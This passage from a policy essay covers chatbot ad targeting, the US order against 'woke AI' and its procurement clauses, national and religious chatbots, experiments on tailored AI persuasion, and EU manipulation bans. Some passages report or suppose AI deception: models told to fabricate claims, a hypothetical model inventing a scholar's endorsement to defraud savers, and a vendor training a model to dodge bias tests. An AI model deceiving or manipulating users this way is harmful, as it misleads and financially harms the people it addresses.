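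OpenAI avoids some of the kinds of ads that got Facebook into trouble. Its *Ad policies*, as updated on November 20, ban political ads and ads for individual homes or jobs. They also ban ads that "meaningfully" refer to religion, which might exclude a shop selling rosaries. Approved American advertisers can promote mortgages, credit cards and insurance. The policies describe extra vetting for these companies but, unlike Meta's, set no separate targeting rules for their products.

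### How the excluded topics compare with Article 9

Meta promised not to use conversations about certain sensitive topics for ads. Its list, as reported in Ars Technica's *Meta won't allow users to opt out of targeted ads*, closely follows Article 9 of the GDPR, even including trade union membership. OpenAI's rules instead determine which conversations can have an ad beneath them.

| Category in Article 9 | Does Meta name it as an excluded topic? | Where OpenAI shows no ads |
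|---|---|---|
| Religious or philosophical beliefs | Yes, both | Contentious social, cultural or identity issues |
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Contentious social, cultural or identity issues |
| Political opinions | Yes | Political advocacy, persuasion or campaigning |
| Trade union membership | Yes | Not named |
| Health | Yes | Sensitive conditions of the user, family or close friends |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Contentious social, cultural or identity issues |
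| Sex life | Not named | Sexual or erotic content |
| Genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone | Not named | Not named |

Meta introduced its list with "such as", so the gaps in it may not mean much. The bigger difference is that Meta excludes conversations by topic, while Article 9 also covers what a company can deduce from a chat about something else, such as cooking. TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* adds that people define "sensitive" differently and that Meta's software could misclassify a conversation.

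OpenAI's placement rules keep ads out of a conversation about a user's illness, but do not state whether the system can use that conversation to choose an ad for a later chat about holidays. Neither the help page nor the ad policies list personal traits that the system must ignore. OpenAI can also change its rules without anyone else's approval. At launch it kept ads away from health topics generally, but since April it has allowed them in some conversations where users seek medical advice.

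Article 9 omits age and sex, and neither company adds them to its list of excluded subjects. A list copied from European law would therefore not prevent every kind of targeting that caused trouble for Facebook. OpenAI has so far avoided part of the European problem by not initially offering personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

### Seeing, correcting and switching off an inference

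ChatGPT users can read, edit and delete their saved memories. Users who get ads can also see the topics the ad system associates with them and open an explanation of any ad. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot goes a little further by introducing each ad with an explanation of how it relates to the conversation, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

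It is harder to see how memory changed an answer. A user can repeat the question in a "temporary chat", which does not use memory, and compare the replies, but any two replies will differ somewhat by chance. CITP needed four answers to each question from 160 people to detect the average slant, so one person is unlikely to notice it in her own account.

She could also ask the chatbot what it has worked out about her, as a columnist recommends in The Star's *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026). The reply may surprise her, but it is not a reliable record of how the model reached its earlier answers. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested a similar kind of self-report. Researchers gave models three facts about a person, had them write a personalized response, and asked them to sort their own claims into facts, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and fabrications.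 According to the study's full title, such "self-monitoring misleads".

Users can fairly easily correct a mistake in a saved memory. A Christian caterer, for example, can delete a note that says he keeps Ramadan. Ad topics are harder to fix, since OpenAI's help page describes how to delete all of a user's ad data but not how to correct a single topic. OpenAI may keep the deleted data for up to 30 days, but stops using it for ads.

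ChatGPT users can turn off memory, ad personalization, or only the use of past chats and memories for ads. With personalization off, they still see ads based on the current conversation. To avoid ads altogether, free users must pay for a more expensive plan or accept fewer messages and lose features such as image generation. Meta offers less choice. Its users can adjust their ad preferences and unlink their accounts, but a spokesperson told Ars Technica that "there isn't an opt out for this feature." Anyone who wants to keep all chatbot conversations out of Meta's ad system has to stop using the chatbot.

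Europeans can also request a copy of their data, as the participants in the study by Dash and colleagues did. The copy would show a user that ChatGPT had saved a note about her church choir. It probably would not show that the note had changed the model's answer about abortion, because the change might appear only in the answer's wording.

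## Governments and communities that set their own terms

OpenAI decides what ChatGPT remembers and which options appear in its menu, but a government can bargain with the company or pass a law. The United States sets conditions for the AI models it buys, and other countries want their own versions of ChatGPT. China regulates the labels that companies attach to users. Religious and political communities have less power over the large developers, so a few people have built chatbots for these communities.

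### The order against "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool whose answers are not manipulated in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its images.

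Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". An official who asks for the Catholic case against abortion can therefore get it. A vendor could presumably also offer a "Catholic" setting, because the user would know about the viewpoint and have chosen it. A developer that secretly designed a model to argue against abortion by default would break the rule.

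The order is more lenient toward menus than the Ninth Circuit was in its 2008 Roommates.com decision, because the order protects users from hidden slant, while housing law protects people from being excluded. A rental agency's chatbot with a clearly labeled "no children" option could comply with the order and still violate housing law.

Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, called this "pretty light touch" in a news story reposted by FIPA, a Canadian information-rights group. He argued that the order does not prohibit an ideological agenda, as long as the vendor discloses how it guided the model. But users may never learn what a vendor discloses to an agency. A veteran who asks a government chatbot about benefits is unlikely to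 see a document that the vendor sent to the contracting office.

The order is also less neutral than the rule it lays down. It singles out DEI as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, and lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among the concepts it objects to. If an official asked why Black Americans are less likely than white Americans to own their homes, a truthful answer would mention past discrimination in mortgage lending, but someone who disliked that answer could call it DEI.

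Nextgov's *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem* (2026) calls a model without built-in bias "an impossible objective". That is probably right, since any choice of training data favors some views over others. A ban on deliberate, undisclosed slant is more realistic, and the word "intentionally" in the order's rule for developers suggests that the rule is such a ban. A liberal lean that a model picked up unintentionally from its training data might not break that rule, although the order also requires the model itself to be neutral.

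### From the order to the contract

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask anyone selling them a language model for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, resources that help people use it properly, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about the system prompt, the content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

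A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains the clearest version of the exception. It requires default answers to be neutral "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective", which is close to OpenAI's own rule on objectivity. The vendor must also test for bias, using "prompt pairs" where feasible. For example, a tester might ask for a speech supporting a Republican and another supporting a Democrat, then check whether the model made the same effort on both. The department can withhold payment if the vendor does not fix a problem in time.

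Read literally, the Energy Department's clause contains two principles that conflict, and it does not specify which takes priority. Default answers may not "disadvantage" any viewpoint, but a truthful answer about measles vaccination disadvantages the view that the vaccine does more harm than good. Allyn (2025), a reporter for the American radio network NPR, quotes a technologist who wondered whether a statement about the importance of that vaccine now counts as political.

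The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for agencies across the government, changed its mind twice about how much to demand.

| Version of GSA's clause | Effort required of the vendor | Treatment of ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the two principles | Bans manipulating answers in favor of dogmas, with DEI as the example |
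| June 2026 draft | Must ensure compliance | Keeps the ban but no longer names DEI, and lists ways a slant could enter, such as training data and system prompts |
| October 2026 clause | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively | Drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments, but lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

The June draft was stricter about bias than the March one, although GSA had relaxed many of its other demands, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Contractors objected that they often sell or operate a model that another company trained. An industry coalition told GSA that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry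 concerns, comments show*). The data-analysis company Palantir, which offers its customers other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a final clause that gave the contractors much of what they wanted. But the government can still run automated tests for bias and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend use of the model at any time. The word "unsolicited" keeps the distinction between a viewpoint the user requested and one the model produced unprompted, but it does not settle what counts as ideological. Under the June draft, the government did not have to reveal its tests in advance. A vendor facing secret tests might train its model to say less about race, even when the facts are well established, to reduce the risk of failing.

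The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. In an October 20 memo, it told its buyers that compliance is mandatory and supplied contract language that each part of the department can adapt to enforce both principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells one model to several agencies may therefore have to meet several definitions of neutrality.

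### How vendors responded

There is little public evidence that vendors changed their models because of the order. The day after Trump signed it, OpenAI said its work on objectivity already made ChatGPT consistent with the requirements, according to The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025). Microsoft declined to comment, and Elon Musk's company xAI did not answer a question about how the order would affect its chatbot, Grok. That September, Google, OpenAI and the software company Box told IT Brew (2025) that their contract negotiations did not yet involve the order. A GSA official said the leading developers nevertheless knew what the government expected.

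Once the guidance took effect, vendors could meet its minimum requirements mostly with documents that large developers already produce. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and sets no minimum level of detail for their documents. The guidance also tells agencies to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although the government had already signed contracts with most major developers.

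Hickok's strongest example is Grok. A coalition that included her organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complained to the budget office that Grok had promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated talking points used to deny the Holocaust. It is hard to think of answers that would violate the truth-seeking principle more clearly. As of March 2026, the administration was still expanding its use of Grok, which was available on a Pentagon platform with more than three million users. The government's version may behave differently from the public one, but outsiders cannot check.

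Hickok also points out that complaints about a biased answer usually go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. This criticism of the guidance is only partly fair, because agencies must create a process for their own staff to report violations. The guidance doesn't guarantee such a process for members of the public who use an agency's chatbot.

Other critics argue that the order is illegal. In letters published by his office, Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged AI companies to fight it as an unconstitutional attempt to make them adopt political viewpoints. The government's best defense is that a customer can choose what to buy, and the order says that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately. That defense would be weaker if the order changed the models everyone else uses. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company that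 wants federal contracts may prefer to adjust the one it sells to the public.

### A ChatGPT for one country

Few governments can afford to develop a leading AI model, but many want one suited to their country's languages, laws and customs. OpenAI offers to adapt its models through its OpenAI for Countries program, whose first phase was meant to include 10 projects with individual countries or regions. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains what these partners can change.

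A national version of ChatGPT may change the language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. Information that matters for safety must remain easy to get. If a local law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT has to tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything added. For example, a user in a country that bans criticism of its king would learn that the law had kept something about the monarchy out of the answer, and could look for it elsewhere.

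These notices would make censorship by ChatGPT more visible than censorship usually is. They would not do much to reveal a change of emphasis, such as an answer that begins with a government's achievements and mentions its prisons in the last paragraph. Such a slant would break OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts, but a user who sees only the national version would have trouble detecting it.

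OpenAI also makes these commitments only for products that it provides directly to consumers. If a ministry builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, the company's red-line principles still apply, but its promise to flag omissions does not seem to.

The documented example is Estonia, where OpenAI has been testing a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. This case is fairly easy because a student preparing for an Estonian exam needs to know what it covers, and a tutor that follows the American curriculum would be less useful. But a curriculum includes judgments about history, so a tutor that follows it reflects the education ministry's choices. Some families in Estonia's large Russian-speaking minority may remember the Soviet period differently and dispute those choices.

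The United Arab Emirates would be a harder test. OpenAI is reportedly working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a ChatGPT that suits the country's dialect, culture and laws, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*. The country punishes insults to its rulers and to religion, so OpenAI might have to choose between displaying many notices and giving up its promise. Most residents are foreigners, so it is also unclear whose culture the chatbot would reflect.

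The US budget office's guidance lets American agencies ask whether a vendor has modified a model to comply with a foreign government's rules. An agency negotiating a contract could therefore ask a vendor about changes it made for Abu Dhabi.

### China's rules on user labels

China's best-known AI rules, the generative AI measures that took effect in August 2023, govern what chatbots may say and require services to uphold "core socialist values". An earlier set of rules covers how companies classify their users and, in one respect, gives individuals more control than American or European law does.

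China's provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on March 1, 2022, apply to services such as video apps, news feeds and online shops. Article 17 requires a service to let users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and choose or delete the labels behind those recommendations. Article 10 bars companies from using illegal or harmful keywords as labels, a rule that Facebook's "Jew hater" category would have broken.

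The Chinese right to delete a label isn't limited to a list of sensitive traits, as Europe's Article 9 is, so it could also cover "new mother" or "bargain hunter". A user doesn't have to prove that the label is wrong or explain why she objects to it. But even if she deleted every label, her feed would not be free of the government's preferences, because the same provisions require companies to promote mainstream values.

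It is unclear whether this right extends to chatbots. The 2022 provisions define recommendation technology broadly enough to include algorithms that generate content, and the 2023 measures require many chatbot providers to register under the system those provisions created. The provisions therefore probably cover a chatbot that labels its users and recommends products based on those labels. But the 2023 measures do not repeat the right to choose or delete labels. They require providers to handle requests to see, correct or delete personal information, and to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief and sex. Draft rules that China published in December 2025 for chatbots with humanlike personalities included an option to delete chat history, but that option does not cover what the system inferred from the chats.

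The 2022 approach also relies on labels that users can delete, such as a shopping app's "interested in baby clothes" tag. A chatbot that works from remembered notes may not have such labels. To give its users the same control, a regulator would have to make companies let them see and remove the notes that influenced an answer, which companies may not be able to identify reliably.

### Chatbots built for one community

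A religious community cannot make OpenAI accept a contract clause, but someone can build a chatbot for its members. The argument for building one starts with how general models treat religion. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes two studies from May 2026 that involved researchers at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Mormon church.

In the first study, the researchers asked 20 models about moving from one religious position to another, and then about the reverse move. The models were generally more positive about joining Catholicism, Sikhism or the Bahá'í Faith than about leaving them. For atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses, the pattern was the opposite. In the second study, researchers asked 27 models 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and addiction. The models mentioned religion less often than the 1,125 people in an accompanying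 survey expected. This gives believers a reason to want a different default, though it isn't necessarily a fault, because an atheist whose father has died may not want to hear about prayer.

Raza Merchant built hyder.ai, a chatbot for Shia Muslims, because he thought general models had plenty of information about Islam but lacked the context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately. Shia Muslims are a minority in Islam, so the majority's answer to a question about prayer could be wrong for them. Typing "answer as a Shia Muslim" may help, but the user then has to trust whatever the model learned in training. A chatbot built around chosen sources can at least show which texts it relies on, and people who know the tradition can correct it. This is a good argument for letting groups represent themselves, especially since general models tend to reduce groups to stereotypes.

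The builder of such a chatbot still has to decide which sources count. Longbeard's Magisterium AI answers questions about Catholicism from a library of Church documents and cites them. If asked about abortion, a chatbot that relies on those documents should explain the Church's condemnation of it, while one trained on opinion polls might give a different "Catholic" answer. A builder who chooses Church documents has decided that "Catholic" refers to the institution's teaching rather than its members' views.

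Catholicism at least has an authority that can declare its doctrine. A private company still chooses which documents to include and how much weight to give a papal encyclical compared with a local bishop's letter, but a bishop can publicly correct the company. Shia Islam has several senior scholars whose rulings can differ, and believers often follow a particular one. According to Merchant, hyder.ai is designed to point out these disagreements and identify the scholarly position behind an answer, instead of presenting one opinion as binding on everyone. That is a sensible design, although someone still has to decide which scholars to include. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion quoted by Brown, asks whether a group that trains a model to represent its faith also shapes how users understand that faith.

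Political movements find it harder to decide who speaks for them. In Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, Dennis Petri, who directs an institute on religious freedom, describes being invited to help train an unnamed conservative chatbot. He accepted that conservatives had some reason to complain about existing models and that their perspective deserved to be put into words, but he declined because he thought the product would mainly tell its users what they already believed. He made the same objection to a chatbot from Gloo, a religious technology company, saying it adjusts its spiritual answers to the user's beliefs.

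Petri's objection applies better to some community chatbots than to others. A Shia Muslim who asks when to break her fast wants her tradition's rule, and an argument against fasting wouldn't help her. Magisterium AI can also contradict its users, since a Catholic who thinks abortion should be legal will find little support in Church documents. A chatbot is more likely to mirror its users' views when it adapts to each user, as Petri says Gloo's does, or when its makers choose answers to please their audience.

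Conservatives have no equivalent of Church doctrine that a conservative chatbot could be checked against. American conservatives disagree about tariffs, for example, and they have no bishop or senior scholar to settle the question. The people training the chatbot could have it explain both positions and who holds them, much as hyder.ai is meant to do with its scholars. If they pick one side instead, the chatbot will present that side as the conservative view, even to conservatives who disagree with it.

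## Experiments on AI persuasion tailored to a group

OpenAI does not let its models write political messages designed to sway a demographic group, and the EU limits the personal data that campaigns can use to target one. Both restrictions are easier to defend if an AI persuades people better when it knows their group. Experiments since 2023 suggest that it does, but only slightly. A chatbot can shift opinion by eight or nine percentage points without personal information, and the best estimate is that having this information adds about half a point.

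Most of these experiments work in a similar way. Participants read a message or talk to a chatbot and then rate how much they agree with a political statement. Researchers compare their average rating with that of people who saw no persuasion. To find out whether tailoring helps, they also need a group that gets an untailored message:

Gain from tailoring = effect of the tailored message − effect of the untailored message

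Without that group, an experiment can show that AI persuades people, but not that knowing about them made any difference.

### One message, with and without a profile

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, recruited 8,587 Americans online and asked them about ten traits, including age, ethnicity, religion and party. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, then wrote arguments of about 200 words, each on one of four issues, such as sanctions on China. For most participants, GPT-4 received one to nine of the participant's real traits and was told to use them without revealing that it had them. Other participants got an untargeted message, one based on false traits, or no message.

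Averaged over the four issues, untargeted messages raised support by 6.20 percentage points, correctly targeted ones by 4.83 and wrongly targeted ones by 3.12. The gap between targeted and untargeted messages could easily be chance (P = 0.226). On China, however, targeted messages did clearly worse than untargeted ones, raising support by 7.29 points compared with 11.94. Telling GPT-4 nine of a reader's traits worked no better than telling it one, and no trait worked better than any other.

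Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument may be much the same for everyone, GPT-4 may have misrepresented what each group believes, or it may have reduced each group to a stereotype. If GPT-4 misrepresented the groups, a better model could succeed where it failed. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that their result does not rule out that AI could make tailoring work.

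### GPT-4 as a debate opponent

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to have found a case where tailored AI persuasion succeeded. They had 900 Americans each debate either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

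When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher than in debates between two people who didn't have them. This widely quoted figure combines the effect of debating an AI with the effect of the opponent knowing something about the participant. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 percent, which could be due to chance. Dividing the two results (1.812 / 1.219) gives the gain from tailoring, about 49 percent higher odds.

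The article originally reported this gain as statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published *Author Correction*, which acknowledged a calculation error. The corrected result is not significant (P = 0.07), and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.9 percent lower odds to 127.6 percent higher, so tailoring may have helped a great deal or not at all. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), dated a month after the correction, still repeats the mistaken reading, citing 81.2 percent as the advantage over "a persuader operating without personalization data".

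Human debaters did no better when they had the details, although they had little time to use them. On the topics people felt most strongly about, even GPT-4 with the details had no statistically clear advantage over a human opponent.

### A study large enough to find a small effect

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

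The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the model's replies. The simplest added the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it to the model's prompt. The second fine-tuned models on conversations that included this information along with details such as age, gender and party. In the third, a separate model used the same information to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. Together, these methods added 0.43 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an untailored effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point.

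Other changes mattered more. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.50 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also told some models to connect the issue to the participant's core moral values, which resembles what people fear from tailoring. This worked worse than the basic instruction.

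When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

All three methods gave the model the participant's own opinion and reasons, which are far more informative than a group label such as "Catholic". If that information adds only half a point, a label alone probably adds less.

### Conversations about candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates instead of policies. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The conversations slightly strengthened support among people who already favored the chatbot's candidate and had a larger effect on opponents. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change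 political opinions*, puts the American effect at nearly four points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. Experiments before elections in Canada and Poland produced similar results.

The researchers randomized which candidate the chatbot supported, so this comparison measures how far a chatbot can move voters, not the effect of tailoring. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes what appear to be the same experiments. A post hoc analysis ranked personalization as the most effective strategy in three of them, but a fourth included a control group without personalized answers. The advantage seems to have disappeared there, since the summary calls personalization "again ineffective" in the *Science* study.

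The earlier ranking could have been misleading because a chatbot can more easily personalize its answers to people who talk openly about their views, and those people may be easier to persuade anyway. A randomized control group removes this problem.

### Tests from 2026

Tailoring has had mixed results in fundraising too. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals written by people and by language models. Appeals tailored to the recipient's demographics raised more money than generic ones in the second of two studies but not in the first. Appeals tailored to the wrong demographics did worst in both. The researchers suspect that tailoring worked better in the second study because its human writers addressed their own demographic group, while those in the first wrote for several. If so, people know something about persuading their own group that outsiders can't learn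 from a demographic label.

Newer models are persuasive without tailoring. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions on British policy 4.6 points further than elite debaters, some of them world champions. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from how much information it can supply.

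That study compared AI with people and did not test tailored against untailored messages, but its results are relevant to tailoring. The AI's advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups. Of the 14 traits examined, only a person's initial opinion and knowledge of the issue reliably changed the size of that advantage. Tailoring to a group can help only if groups respond to different arguments, and these results suggest that a fact-heavy argument works on most people.

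No large experiment appears to have repeated the comparison between tailored and untailored messages using models from late 2026, so the half-point estimate could be out of date.

### Why the results differ

Targeted messages can look like a success or a failure depending on what they are compared with, which explains part of the disagreement. In the 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, targeted messages did 1.7 points better than wrongly targeted ones but 1.4 points worse than untargeted ones, though neither difference was statistically significant.

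*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a set of four studies on ads matched to personality, estimates that a well-matched ad would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 than an ad with a typical mismatch. A mismatched ad is a weak baseline, because a campaign that did not know anyone's personality could presumably write a good general ad. The studies also asked people how persuasive they found an ad rather than measuring whether they changed their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

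The type of data may matter as well. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when they matched a person's psychological profile, based on seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. Personality may be a better guide to how to address someone than age or religion, which often predict an individual's views poorly. But richer data do not guarantee a large gain. Tailoring did not produce one in the *Science* study, even though the models had people's own reasons for their opinions.

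Conversation lets a tailored model follow up on what it knows about a person, but it also helps an untailored model. If a woman writes that she opposes an abortion ban because of her daughter, a chatbot can respond to that without a profile of her. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about investments, even the baseline chatbot received each participant's initial choices and reasons. The untailored condition in such experiments is therefore still partly adapted to the individual, even though it lacks a group label. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customized messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

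Message length could help explain the debate result. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, whereas a model in the *Science* study could make more than 25 factual claims in one conversation. A model limited to two sentences has to choose an argument, and being told that its opponent is a 60-year-old Republican might help it choose. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the personal details affected GPT-4's choice of issues more than its writing style. Nobody seems to have tested whether tailoring matters more when messages are short.

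The results also conflict less than they seem to. The 2024 experiment had a margin of error of about two points, as implied by its P-value, so it could not have detected a gain of half a point. The corrected debate result is also compatible with a small gain. Only the *Science* study was large enough to detect one.

### From half a point to votes

Suppose a state with a million voters holds a referendum on banning abortion, and the campaign for the ban gets 100,000 of them to talk to its chatbot. The estimates below rest on several assumptions:

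- Each point on the agreement scale is worth one extra vote for every 100 people.
- The voters respond as the British participants did, and all of them vote.
- The other side has no chatbot.
- After a month, 40 percent of every effect remains. In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o did.

| What the campaign does | Effect in points | Extra votes at once | Extra votes after a month |
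|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an untailored chatbot | 8.5 | 8,500 | 3,400 |
| Adds tailoring | 0.43 more | 430 more | 172 more |
| Tells the chatbot to use facts, instead of only to persuade | 2.29 more | 2,290 more | 916 more |

If all 172 people who switched had planned to vote against the ban, the margin would change by 344 votes, which would matter only in an extremely close referendum. The confidence interval for the immediate gain from tailoring is 220 to 640 votes.

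The real numbers would probably be lower. Someone whose agreement rises from 20 to 28 still opposes the ban and will most likely vote against it. The researchers also paid their participants, and without payment the campaign would struggle to get 100,000 people to discuss abortion with its chatbot for nine minutes.

On these figures, banning tailored persuasion but allowing general persuasion would reduce the chatbot's effect by only about 5 percent. The case for such a ban is therefore weak if its only purpose is to limit how much AI can change people's minds.

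### What the experiments do not measure

A campaign can also use group data to decide whom to contact. The experiments assigned people to messages at random, while a real campaign would look for undecided voters or supporters who might stay home. Even if tailoring a message doesn't make it more persuasive, sending it to those people can win more votes.

The *Science* study followed participants for only a month and did not establish how long the extra effect of tailoring lasts. A chatbot that someone uses every day could influence them differently. *Tailored to you* describes an earlier study in which people were more likely to see a chatbot as a friend when it had access to their previous conversations. Advice from a trusted assistant over several years might be more persuasive than nine minutes with an unfamiliar one. Even a slant as small as the one Princeton found in ChatGPT's answers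 might add up over that time.

Researchers have done only limited tests of deception. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, which increased its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not make it more persuasive. They did not test lies chosen for a particular group, such as telling Spanish-speaking voters the wrong election date, which could keep them from voting without changing their opinions.

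Participants in these experiments also knew they were in a study, and in the election experiments they knew the AI would try to persuade them. But telling people about tailoring may not protect them much. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people pop-up warnings about political ads matched to their personality, and the ads kept a persuasive advantage.

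Average results are a poor guide to how AI persuasion affects the people most at risk. The large studies recruited adults who take online surveys for money, which leaves out children and probably many people with dementia or in a mental health crisis. Hackenburg and Margetts found that targeted messages persuaded people aged 46 and over more than younger people, but one result from an old model is weak evidence about frail or isolated people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticizes earlier research for concentrating on public policy and on samples from the United States and Britain. A policy argument, such as one about sanctions, might work very differently from a scam aimed at elderly churchgoers.

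Tailored messages can also harm a group without persuading it, as when a message written for Catholics insults them with a stereotype. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) examines demographic bias in the targeted text that models write. Measuring only the average change in opinion would not reveal this bias. Facebook's housing ads did harm because some people never saw them, regardless of whether the ads persuaded anyone.

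## Who answers when a group option is used to manipulate

Tailoring a message to a group adds, on average, only about half a point to its effect on opinion. But a swindler can succeed without moving the average, because he needs only a few hundred people to trust him.

Suppose a model maker lets its model write for any religious or ethnic audience. A software company in Germany builds a marketing tool on that model and adds a menu of audiences, including Catholics, Muslims and Russian speakers. A client that sells savings plans picks "Muslims", and the model writes messages falsely claiming that respected scholars have approved the plan as interest-free and that savers can withdraw their money at any time. Five hundred people lose an average of €4,000.

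An honest Islamic bank would want the same menu option, so the option is not obviously the problem. But the fraud would have been harder without the option, and even harder without the model.

### What the EU bans as manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices, whatever safeguards a company adds. Two of the bans concern manipulation and have applied since February 2025. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets them, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what they mean.

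The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), has four conditions:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to impair people's ability to make an informed decision appreciably, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

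A subliminal technique might be an image that flashes too quickly to notice. A purposefully manipulative technique exploits biases or personal weaknesses. Under the guidelines, this includes highly persuasive messages tailored with someone's personal data, if they lead to significant harm. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information in a way that undermines free choice. The savings messages are deceptive because of their claims about the scholars and withdrawals; writing them for Muslims would not be enough to make them deceptive. According to the European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, advertising that complies with the law is not manipulative in itself.

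The ban doesn't require anyone to intend the harm, and it can even cover a system that learned to deceive during training without anyone wanting it to. However, it may not cover a model's incidental error if the provider has warned users about such errors and added safeguards, and if nobody intended or used the system for a sensitive purpose such as health or elections. So it matters whether the client typed the lie about the scholars, or typed only "sell this to Muslims" and let the model invent an endorsement.

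Under the guidelines, authorities should judge a message aimed at a group by its effect on an average member of that group. This helps the savers' case because a scholar's approval, which means little to most Germans, could be decisive for an observant Muslim who wants to avoid interest.

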